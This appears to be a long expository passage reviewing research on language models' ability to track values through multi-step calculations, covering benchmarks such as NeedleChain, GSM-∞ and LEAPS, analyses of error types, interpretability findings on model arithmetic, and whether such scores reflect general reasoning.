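The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, in which a model looks up a number in each turn and adds it to its total, is a good example of such a diagnosis. To find out which part was difficult, the team also tested three simpler tasks:

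- looking up the number for a word, without keeping a total
- adding two random numbers, without keeping a total
- adding a given number to the running total, without looking anything up

The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was keeping the total, especially while looking up numbers. The total also grew, typically to several hundred after 100 turns, so larger numbers may explain a small part of the decline.

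Earlier errors make new ones more likely, which complicates this kind of diagnosis. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The extra errors they found after wrong answers were therefore new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. Supplying correct values replaces a wrong number and also removes the record of earlier mistakes, and either change could explain an improvement. A test-maker could separate the two effects by correcting only the latest total and leaving the earlier ones wrong.

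Removing old turns from view also improved accuracy. This works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but not for the A-B-C-D problem, where the last step needs B again. Asking models to check their earlier work helped less. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. Qwen3 models in thinking mode barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

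Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier mistakes did not affect the Qwen3 thinking models. Training that rewards right answers may make a model less likely to continue a pattern of wrong ones. These models also start their reasoning afresh in each turn, and the team found that the models did not refer to their earlier answers. Writing out ordinary steps did not protect Gemma 3 models from earlier mistakes in the same way.

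Thinking also let models handle many more numbers at once. Without written steps, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single turn. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and GPT-5 could add over 2,000, all with at least 80% accuracy. These results from 2025 models show that thinking models can differ widely even on a task that involves no planning.

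A few apparent calculation errors were violations of the answer format. When told not to write out its steps, Qwen3-8B sometimes put its working inside the answer markers, as in "39 + 51 = 90". The scoring program accepted only a single number, so it marked this as wrong. Sinha and colleagues tracked such failures separately and found them rare for most of the other models.

The team also looked for a similar effect in published failures of AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many actions. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, involved an agent repeating or building on its own mistakes. The figures were 33% for WebShop, an online shopping test, and 48% for ALFWorld, a test of household tasks. These estimates come from reading descriptions of the failures, so they are much less certain than the results of the controlled test.

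### Chains in which every sentence matters

Filler and distractors make a failure harder to explain. Moon and Lim (2025), in *NeedleChain*, therefore left them out, so that every sentence in the text is a needle. One sentence states a person's salary, and each of the others says that someone earns twice as much as another person, half as much or the same. A chain of four could be:

- A received $320 last week.
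- B earns twice as much as A.
- C earns half as much as B.
- D earns twice as much as C.

The question is how much D earned, and the answer is $640. The sentences appear in this order in a forward chain, in reverse order in a backward chain, and in random order in a mixed chain. All three versions contain the same sentences, so they require the same arithmetic. For comparison, Moon and Lim also wrote texts that state everyone's salary directly and asked for one salary, which is an ordinary single-needle test.

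The tests used chains of 5 to 200 sentences, with 200 problems for each length and order. The longest texts had only about 2,000 tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024.

| Sentences | Single needle | Forward chain | Mixed chain | Backward chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 100% | 95% | 89.5% | 60% |
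| 50 | 100% | 81% | 44.5% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 65.5% | 16.5% | 7% |
| 200 | 100% | 43% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

The model could find any one salary among 200 but could rarely follow a chain through all of them. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern on chains of 20. GPT-4o solved 98% of forward chains and 78.5% of backward ones, while Llama-3.3-70B solved 94% and 63.5%. QwenLong-L1, a related model for long texts, did better than Qwen2.5-32B but still solved only 6.5% of backward chains of 200.

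Thinking reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On chains of 50, Qwen3-32B solved 77.5% of forward, 63% of mixed and 24% of backward chains. QwQ-32B, another thinking model, solved only 19% of backward chains, even though it wrote an average of 7,900 tokens on each, compared with 2,700 on forward chains. Moon and Lim did not test thinking models on longer chains because each answer took too long. All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

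Backward chains were harder than mixed ones, which is surprising because a reader can solve a backward chain by starting with the last sentence and moving up one line at a time. Moon and Lim conclude that reasoning against the direction of the text is difficult in itself. The exact size of the gap between backward and mixed chains is uncertain, because Qwen2.5-32B's score on mixed chains of 50 is 44.5% in one table of results and 25.5% in another. With 200 problems, chance alone would rarely produce such a large discrepancy between the tables.

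A model could also solve these problems without following the chain at all. Every sentence belongs to the chain, and the order of doublings and halvings makes no difference to the result. The answer is therefore

starting salary × 2^(number of doublings − number of halvings)

which for the four sentences gives 320 × 2^(2 − 1) = 640. A test-maker who wants to rule this out could add operations whose order matters, such as "earns $50 more than", or ask about a person in the middle of the chain.

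### What counts as a calculation error

Moon and Lim sorted the wrong answers into three groups. If the model gave no final answer or ignored the required format, they recorded a failure to follow instructions. If the reply left out a name from the text, they recorded an omitted needle. They counted every other wrong answer as a calculation error. By this method, calculation errors were the main problem in shorter chains and omitted needles in longer ones, especially in mixed order.

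The third group, calculation errors, also includes replies whose arithmetic is correct. Suppose a model reads "C earns half as much as B" but halves A's salary instead. It gets 320 ÷ 2 = 160 for C and 2 × 160 = 320 for D. Because the reply mentions everyone, the method records a calculation error, but the mistake was using the wrong person's salary. The method also records a calculation error if the model reads a sentence the wrong way round and makes B earn half as much as C.

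Moon and Lim's results suggest that such mistakes were common. On chains of 50, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower when the chains ran backward than when they ran forward. In their error analysis, they attribute most of this gap to calculation errors. But both versions contain the same doublings and halvings, so although the model may well have made some arithmetic errors, reversing the sentences is more likely to make it confuse the links between people.

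Letting GPT-4o use code did not consistently improve its scores, which also suggests that arithmetic was not the main problem. On forward chains, its score went from 76.5% to 74% at 50 sentences and from 36% to 42.5% at 100. On mixed chains, it fell from 61% to 54% and from 26% to 21.5%. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Code helped much more with adding up all the salaries when the text stated each one directly. With 20 salaries, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5% to 73%. That task requires a long addition but no links between people, so a program can do most of it.

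The count of omitted needles has a different weakness, because Moon and Lim asked the models for "a brief explanation" before the answer. A model that follows this instruction may leave out names it has taken into account, particularly in a chain of 200. This may also affect the finding that in chains of 200 the missing names came mostly from the middle of the logical order, regardless of where their sentences appeared in the text. Moon and Lim describe this as getting lost in the middle of the reasoning, but a brief explanation would also tend to give the start and end of a chain and skip the middle. Asking for every intermediate salary would show whether the models lost track of the middle names or only left them out of the explanation.

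### Checking every written step

When a model writes out every value, a program can find the first wrong one. Panda and colleagues did this with procedures that state every operation in order, such as S3 = S1 + S2 and then S4 = S3 − S2. The model receives two starting numbers and does not need to search or plan. The team varied the number of steps from 5 to 95 and let a step use results from up to seven steps earlier. They tested 15 open models, from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, on 55,000 problems.

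Their program checks whether each value follows from the model's own earlier values. If a model overlooks "minus 5" in the A-B-C-D problem and gets 42 for C, its 56 for D counts as correct, because 14 + 42 is 56. This separates the original mistake from its consequences. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) makes the same distinction, using a case where a model had to find the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33. The remainder is 1, but the model wrote 29, got three more remainders wrong and used them in later calculations. Its final answer agreed with its written steps, so comparing the two would not have exposed the mistake.

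The correct prefix is the share of steps a model completes before its first error. The A-B-C-D problem has five operations, so the model that miscalculates 3 × 14 has a correct prefix of 0%, the one that overlooks "minus 5" has 20%, and the one that uses A in the last step has 80%. The measure therefore distinguishes the first two models, which both answered 70, and shows that the third, which answered 88, went wrong only at the last step.

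Ten of the 15 models showed their steps in at least half of their replies. Their average correct prefix fell from 89% in procedures with 5 steps to 28% in those with 95. In absolute terms, they completed more steps in the longer procedures, about 27 compared with 4 or 5. If every step had the same chance p of being right, the average correct prefix over n steps would be

(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

If a model has a 96.1% chance of getting each step right, the correct prefix, meaning the steps before its first error, will cover on average 89% of a 5-step calculation and 25% of a 95-step one. These figures are close to what Panda and colleagues found, so the fall in the correct prefix isn't evidence that models become less accurate as they go on. Their results don't rule out such a decline either, because they average over models with very different error rates.

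Allowing steps to refer further back also lowered the correct prefix, from 46% when a step could use only the previous result to 37% when it could go back four steps. Raising the limit to seven steps made no further difference. When the limit rose from one step to two, the share of problems with every step correct fell from 27% to 21%, but final answers did not get worse. The share of correct first answers rose slightly, from 32% to 33%.

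One likely reason is that some steps stop mattering when a procedure can skip over them. Panda and colleagues print this example, with starting numbers 8 and 7:

S3 = 8 + 7 = 15
S4 = 15 − 7 = 8
S5 = 8 − 7 = 1
S6 = 8 − 7 = 1
S7 = 7 + 1 = 8

The last step uses S5, so a mistake in S6 would not change the answer. Seven of the ten models answered between 12% and 20% of the problems correctly despite a wrong step. Some of these models may also have corrected themselves, since the program judged only the first value they wrote for each step.

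The team also classified each model's first error. The table gives the results for four models with 14 to 30 billion parameters, as a share of the replies that showed intermediate values. A small remainder of these replies used the wrong operation.

| Model | Every step correct | Arithmetic error | Wrong or swapped values | Skipped a step or stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37% | 35% | 22% | 5% |
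| Magistral Small | 34% | 59% | 4% | 4% |
| Sarvam-30B | 26% | 19% | 21% | 31% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 24% | 32% | 37% | 4% |

Sarvam-30B and Nemotron 3 Nano completed a similar share of procedures without error but failed in different ways. Sarvam-30B often skipped steps or stopped early, so a calculator would help it little. A calculator would help Magistral Small much more, although many of its arithmetic errors were approximations that a wider tolerance would accept. Arithmetic was the most common first error across the ten models, but wrong values, swapped values and skipped steps together rose from 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest.

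As in NeedleChain, "arithmetic error" covers the errors that fit no other category, but here it is much narrower. The program records an arithmetic error only after checking that the model didn't skip the step, use the wrong operation or get a value that other available numbers would produce. A model that copies 6.049 as 6.094 and then adds correctly would probably still be placed in this category. A miscalculation with small whole numbers can also match the result of another pair by chance, in which case the program misses the arithmetic error.

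The strongest models made very few errors on the easier problems. Panda and colleagues had step-by-step data for all 15 models only on addition and mixed-operation problems in which the starting numbers were between 0 and 1 and each step used the previous result. On these problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99% of replies and Kimi K2.5 in 97.5%, compared with 63% for Qwen3-14B. On the full test, which includes multiplications with enormous results, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each answered only about 56% of problems correctly.

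The method depends on the model writing out its intermediate values. The model with the highest overall accuracy, gpt-oss-120b, did so in only 15.5% of its replies, so its correct prefix is measured on a small and possibly unusual sample. Counting the steps in a reply is also not enough, because only 37% of replies with the right number of steps had every step correct. This was partly because some models restated the procedure without calculating anything.

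### How models do arithmetic internally

Even if the program correctly identifies an arithmetic error, the written steps don't show how the model produced the wrong number. Some researchers have studied models' internal computations to find out, mostly in small open models that answer immediately.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four models combined many simple rules rather than using a single procedure like the one children learn at school. For 226 − 68, for example, one unit in Llama-3-8B responds when the result lies between 150 and 180 and makes all the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Other units respond to other patterns in the inputs or the result, and together all these units favour 158. About 200 such units in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The experiments covered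 only numbers that fit into one token, which for this model means up to 1,000.

With longer numbers, carrying becomes a problem. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined its activations at each digit of the answer. A smaller sum shows what they found:

123 + 392 + 136 = 651

The first digit depends on the carry from the tens and units. They add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the model has to carry 1. According to Wen and colleagues, the model represents this 1.51 approximately and rounds it down. A small inaccuracy doesn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.99 it can turn a carry of 1 into 2 and make the digit wrong by one. Errors were concentrated where the contribution was close to a whole number of hundreds. A simple classifier could often read the correct digit from the activations even when the model wrote the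 wrong one.

The same account does not explain multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gave five small models nearly 17,000 multiplications and found no such concentration of errors. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. This pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so different models may multiply in different ways.

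These results suggest that a value wrong by about 1% is more likely to be a miscalculation than the result of using the wrong number, which usually causes a larger error. The size of the error is not a reliable guide, however, because miscalculations can also be large. For example, answering 52 instead of 42 for 3 × 14 is off by almost a quarter.

There is also some evidence that finding a value and calculating with it are separate processes inside a model. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small model trained for the task used the same internal parts to add two plain numbers and to add two variables whose values it had to look up first. Shan and colleagues found something similar when larger models counted records without writing them down. Switching off the parts of the network that gather information from all the records changed the count by 54.5% in Qwen3-8B and 24.7% in Gemma 4 E4B, while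 switching off random parts changed it by 6% at most. If this separation holds more generally, a model could retrieve the right numbers and still fail to combine them.

Larger models can also struggle with arithmetic when the numbers are long. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models added almost perfectly even with little or no written reasoning, but they multiplied and divided badly without it. With reasoning, a single calculation could take between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens, so a model could reach its token limit on one multiplication. A test of whether a model can keep track of values should therefore use small whole numbers, with long ones only in a separate version that tests arithmetic.

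## What the scores say about general reasoning

A score on a multi-step test shows how often a model solves problems of that kind. People who build and use these tests disagree about what else it shows.

One view is that the tests measure a component of all reasoning. A proof relies on results from pages earlier, and a programmer looking for a bug has to know what value each variable holds at each point. A model that loses track of the 42 in the A-B-C-D problem should have trouble with both. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *h1* that research mathematics, debugging and scientific work all require a model to solve intermediate steps, carry the results forward and know which still matter.

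Others think the scores reflect a separate skill of handling long text. Models that do the arithmetic perfectly when given only the sentences they need can fail when the same sentences are scattered among 100,000 tokens of other material. Good reasoning doesn't help a model that attends to the wrong sentence. Yen and colleagues treat state tracking as one of several long-context abilities.

The tests may also measure little more than bookkeeping. Computers have reliably updated balances and swapped list entries for decades, and Lee's short program followed 1,000 room swaps in a quarter of a millisecond. Speed at long division is a poor measure of a mathematician's ability. Similarly, a model that hands the bookkeeping to a program has arguably reasoned better than one that works through every step itself.

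If the tests measure a component of all reasoning, models that do well on them should also do well on short reasoning problems, and practice on chains of calculations should improve other reasoning. If the tests measure skill with long text, the ranking of models should change as the text grows. If they measure bookkeeping, a code tool should remove most failures, and practice should improve little else. Lee's results support the prediction about code, since GPT-6 Sol solved none of 30 swap problems alone and 27 when it could run code.

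### Calculating while remembering

The idea of a shared component has a precedent in psychology. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and psychologists often measure it with an operation-span task. A participant sees a simple calculation, such as (9 ÷ 3) − 2 = 1, decides whether it is correct, and then sees a word to remember. After several rounds, the participant tries to recall all the words in order. The arithmetic is easy, but it keeps people from repeating the words to themselves, so the score reflects how much they can remember while attending to another task.

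People who recall more words tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems such as completing a pattern of shapes. In 2005, two groups of psychologists disagreed about how strong this relationship is. *Working Memory and Intelligence*, by Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, combined 86 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence. Kane, Hambrick and Conway replied in *Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence Are Strongly Related Constructs* that the link with fluid intelligence was stronger. They reanalysed 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults, estimated what the different tests of each ability had in common, and found a median correlation of 0.72 between the two abilities.

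Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common:

0.48² = 23%
0.72² = 52%

Both groups agreed that working memory and intelligence are not the same, and even the higher estimate leaves about half of the variation unexplained. A single task is also a weak basis for judging how closely the two are related. Operation span, for example, depends partly on a person's arithmetic and memory for words, and combining several different tasks reduces the influence of these particular skills.

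Even a high correlation between two abilities doesn't mean that training one improves the other. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training and found no convincing evidence that the training raised intelligence.

### From people to models

*MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024), a set of 21 tests in Russian, includes one in which models calculate expressions with several operations. The researchers intend it to measure sequential reasoning, which the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an influential account of human abilities, counts as part of fluid intelligence. The theory explains why they chose the task, but it can't show that the task measures the same ability in a model. All the numbers are on one line, so the model doesn't have to search for them. The model is also asked to answer with a single number, which leaves little room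 for written steps, so the score depends heavily on how much the model can calculate internally.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same theory to compare AI systems with a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each. One of these is working memory, with 2 of its points given for working memory for text. One example task is to take the list 10, 20, 30, add 40 to the end and then reverse it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received the full 2 points for text, but GPT-5 scored only 4 out of 10 for working memory overall because it did poorly with sounds, images and video.

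GPT-4 got a perfect score on short lists but almost zero on the long expressions in ∞Bench. These results are compatible, since an adult who can reverse four numbers might still fail to add up thousands of them without paper. But they show that a model's score on short lists is weak evidence of how well it can do long calculations.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a model's context as its working memory, and long contexts as an inefficient substitute for the ability to store new long-term memories. The comparison with human working memory is loose, because people can hold only a few items in mind at once and lose them when distracted, while a context keeps every word unchanged. If a model took the operation-span task as a text, the words to remember would still be there at the end. The model's difficulty is picking out the right words, for example when the text contains many old values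 as well as the current one.

The comparison is even looser because most tests let models write out intermediate values, while psychologists don't let participants write the words down. Making a model answer at once is the closest equivalent to the human task, since the model then has to carry those values in its activations. Even then, operation span measures how many separate items a person can hold, whereas a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. Tang and colleagues also found that models gathered the relevant changes at the end of a text instead of updating a running state the way a person would have to.

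So the human correlation can't simply carry over to models. Researchers have to measure how scores are related in models themselves.

### How model rankings change with length

GSM-∞ allows a first check, because Zhou and colleagues tested ten models both without distractors and in longer texts that contained distractors. The table ranks the models by their average area scores.

| Model | Without distractors | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
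|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models, the formula is

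1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Between the first and last columns, the squared differences add up to 62, of which DeepSeek-V3 alone contributes 36. The correlation is therefore

1 − 6 × 62 / 990 = 0.62

The ranking of the models at 8,000 tokens has a correlation of 0.96 with their ranking without distractors, and at 16,000 tokens the correlation is 0.92. Ranking the models by their average score over all three lengths also gives 0.92, so most of the change at 32,000 tokens doesn't show up in the average.

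Even the correlation of 0.62 overstates the agreement, because it is raised by the three weakest models, which take the last three places in every column. Among the other seven, the correlation falls from 0.89 at 8,000 tokens to 0.75 at 16,000 and −0.11 at 32,000. At the longest length, scores on short problems still separated strong models from weak ones but didn't predict the order of the strong ones.

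With only ten models, the correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. Leaving out DeepSeek-V3 raises the correlation to 0.83. The models in third to seventh place at 32,000 tokens all scored between 314 and 377, so their exact order means little. DeepSeek-V3's fall is harder to dismiss, because without distractors it led the next model by more than 750 points.

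The scores support the view that handling long text requires a skill of its own, at least for these models from 2024 and early 2025. Every problem in the comparison is the same sort of school arithmetic, so the scores don't measure other kinds of reasoning.

### Which abilities go together

LEAPS covers a wider range of tasks, with six tests of state tracking and six of pattern learning, in which a model has to infer a tendency from many examples. In one pattern-learning test, the model predicts a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games, and in another it ranks research papers according to someone's past preferences. Yen and colleagues compared the scores of 23 models, excluding open thinking models, on all 12 tests with texts of 96,000 tokens.

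Most of the state-tracking tests correlated moderately strongly with one another, and most also correlated strongly with pattern-learning tests. For example, models that were better at following changes to program code also tended to be better at predicting chess moves and forecasting world events. If state tracking were a sharply separate skill, its tests should correlate much more with each other than with predicting chess moves. The results suggest a broader common factor but don't identify it. Every test used a long text, so the factor could be skill with long text or the general quality of the model. Adding short reasoning tests would help tell the two apart.

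Scores on the cups test, in which models follow balls as cups change places, correlated weakly with scores on every other test. Because the cups test is one of the purest tests of following changes, this result is evidence against the idea that such tests measure a component of all reasoning. But the correlations may be low only because the test was too hard. Many models do no better than guessing on long cups problems, and differences between scores near the guessing level are mostly chance. Chance also affects the other correlations, since with 23 models a correlation below about 0.4 is hard to distinguish from zero. Repeating the comparison with texts short enough for models to solve some cups problems would show whether the test measures a separate skill.

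The AA-LCR results of August 2025 point to another mismatch with general reasoning tests, on which thinking models usually lead. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-4.1, which does not think before it answers but accepts a million tokens, did better than the thinking models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini. DeepSeek-R1 had come first on GSM-∞ without distractors and solved far more of Pan and Williams's bare calculations than GPT-4.1, but this evidently didn't make it better at answering questions about company reports.

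However, the three best models on AA-LCR were all thinking models: OpenAI's o3 with 69%, xAI's Grok 4 with 68% and a thinking version of Qwen3-235B with 67%. The comparison with o1-mini is also between an older model and a newer one that can take in much more text. Thinking therefore seems to help with long documents, but only in models that also handle long text well. A ranking on short reasoning problems is a poor guide for choosing a model to read such documents.

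A more basic weakness of comparing models is that their scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests have nothing in common, because larger and newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing models of similar general ability, or by training a single model on one task and seeing what else improves.

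### Practice on chained problems

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on chains of linked school problems from GSM8K. In one chain, the first answer is that a babysitter earned $10. A wallet in the next problem costs ten times that amount, and the answer is that the buyer is still $5 short. The last problem uses the 5 as the number of pages in a letter that someone sends to two friends twice a week, and the task is to calculate how many pages that makes in a year.

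5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040

The team trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. Training began with single problems and moved up to chains of five. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with one trained on ordinary single problems.

| Test | Before training | After single problems | After chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of two school problems | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
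| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| AIME 2024, a harder competition | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| LongBench-v2, questions on long texts | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |
| Hash-hop, links between random strings | 16.0% | 14.8% | 18.7% |

Practice on chains clearly helped with other chains, and the gain in logic was also large. The other improvements were smaller. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so doubling the score meant solving about three on average instead of one or two. The 2.9-point gain on LongBench-v2, which has about 500 questions, could be due to chance. Scores fell slightly on geometry problems and the Game of Life simulation.

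Part of the difference on the outside tests could also come from longer training, because the model trained on single problems seems to have had only 200 training steps, compared with 1,000 for the model trained on chains. The team did check the effect of training length on the chains themselves. A model trained on single problems for equally long still solved only 37% of chains of two.

The results also indicate that linking problems requires something beyond solving each one. Before training, the model got 82.8% of single problems right. If that were all it needed, it should have solved

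0.828² = 69%

of chains of two, about twice as many as it did. After training on chains, the expected figure was 74% and the actual one 58.5%, so the model had closed much of the gap. This supports the idea of a trainable skill of carrying values forward. Some of the original gap could have a simpler cause, because putting a new number into a school problem can make it harder or less natural.

*R-Horizon* (2025), a similar study with harder problems, reports that training on linked mathematics problems raised accuracy on pairs of AIME 2024 problems by 17.4 points more than training on the original problems did. The gain is large, but the test again consists of linked problems, so it shows little about other kinds of reasoning.

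### From invented problems to real questions

GSM-∞ problems can also be used to train models. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on several types of computer-generated problems, including GSM-∞ problems with 2 to 20 operations and no distractors. They then tested the models on questions that require combining facts from several passages, mostly from Wikipedia. The training problems contained only invented facts, so the models couldn't have learned any of the answers from them.

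Scores improved on all five sets of real questions, and the trend was similar across types of training problems. The most striking gains came from PhantomWiki, a set of invented biographies with questions such as who is the nephew of the friend of a person with a certain hobby. Training on it raised the scores of Qwen3-0.6B by 56% to 131%. These are relative gains for a very small model, and PhantomWiki's questions resemble the real ones much more than arithmetic does. Training on real questions still worked better.

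The training method also matters. Kabra and colleagues found that models trained to imitate worked solutions improved on the invented problems but not on the real questions. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which had to work out their own solutions, did improve on the real questions.

The type of chain makes a difference too, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, found with logic problems. In the simplest version, each rule has the form "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal". Richer versions add "and", "not", "or" and rules that apply to everyone. The team measured how much training a model needed to reach 90% accuracy as the proofs became deeper. The number of training steps was proportional to

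depth^γ

where γ was 1.05 for the simplest rules and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training with simple rules (2^1.05 = 2.1) and six times as much with the richest ones (2^2.60 = 6.1).

The richest rules also helped most on other tasks, raising the average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning by up to 10.66 percentage points, while the gains from simpler rules soon levelled off. RULER's variable tracking and NeedleChain's salary chains are closer to the simple rules, since each link depends on only one earlier value. Training on such chains would probably improve other reasoning less than training on problems that combine several values in different ways.

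Wang and colleagues conclude that models' difficulties with long reasoning don't come from a fundamental limit of their design. Their experiments support this for the depths tested but can't rule out a limit at greater depths. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) describes the question of how far such training carries over as "actively debated".

### When the long text is the model's own

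The ability to handle long text can also affect reasoning. In *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adjusted how Llama-3-8B represents positions in a text. A moderate adjustment raised the length it could handle well from 9,000 to 32,000 tokens, but a larger one raised it only to 17,000. They then trained each version on the same worked mathematics solutions. The versions that handled long text better generally became better at mathematics, even though the test problems were short.

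In another experiment, the team extended the context window of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training it on worked solutions. The model scored 28% on AIME problems, compared with 15% without the extension, and 88.7% on MATH-500, compared with 85%.

The likely link is that a model's own reasoning can become a long text. Many of the training solutions were longer than 8,000 tokens, the most that the original Llama-3-8B could take in. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering has to find its earlier results in what it has already written. Yang and colleagues give examples in which models misquoted expressions from earlier in a problem or repeated the same words until they ran out of space. Skill with long text and skill at reasoning are therefore hard to separate in thinking models.

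The result does not mean that extending a model's context always improves its reasoning. When the team compared eight published models, those with contexts of 128,000 tokens averaged 49% on AIME, compared with 43% for those with 32,000. But scores within the long-context group ranged from 15% to 75%, so other differences in training mattered far more than context size.

### Evidence of a shared mechanism

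When practice on one task improves performance on another, the model may be using the same internal process for both. The improvement may also come from habits that reinforcement learning can teach, such as writing out more steps, checking work or not stopping early. These habits would improve scores on many tests even if the model had no common mechanism for holding values.

Kabra and colleagues found that their models' written reasoning contained more correct intermediate answers as training went on. This fits the idea that the models learned to carry results forward, but they would show the same change if they had only learned to read the text more carefully.

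Looking inside the models would be a more direct test. Shan and colleagues identified parts of two models that find the next record while the model is writing a list. Switching off those parts while a model works on a proof or a logic puzzle would show whether it needs them for that too. If accuracy fell much more than after switching off random parts of the same layers, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. The existing evidence is narrower, since the small model in *Assign and Add* shared parts only between two kinds of addition.

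### New mathematics and long logs

By late 2026, language models were proving new theorems and solving problems that had been open for decades. In the same year, leading models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed on long series of simple updates. This suggests that not all advanced reasoning requires following thousands of updates.

One reason they can is that a proof makes different demands from a log. Mathematicians divide a long proof into smaller results, state each one clearly and refer back to it when they need it. The steps also differ from one another, so a misplaced one tends to stand out. In a log of swaps, thousands of lines look alike, and a model that follows the wrong item for one line gets no sign of the mistake.

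Failed attempts also matter less in mathematics. If a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

and a reliable checker can pick out the correct one. A test of a long log usually counts a single attempt, and the only sure way to check the answer is to work through the log again.

A research project can use programs and a lot of computation, whereas the models in these tests often had limited computation and no way to run code. These limits account for some of their failures.

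A low score on thousands of identical updates is weak evidence that a model reasons poorly, and a model that succeeds in research mathematics may still fail to keep an accurate stock list. Reasoning does require a model to keep some intermediate results, but usually dozens rather than thousands. A test with a few dozen varied operations, in which the model may write out its steps, is therefore closer to what reasoning requires than a long log of updates.

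The tests involve more than bookkeeping. Lee's test on long conversations showed that a program that does the updating helps little when the hard part is deciding from the text what has changed. Problems that include such decisions are better tests of reasoning than problems in which every line has the same form.
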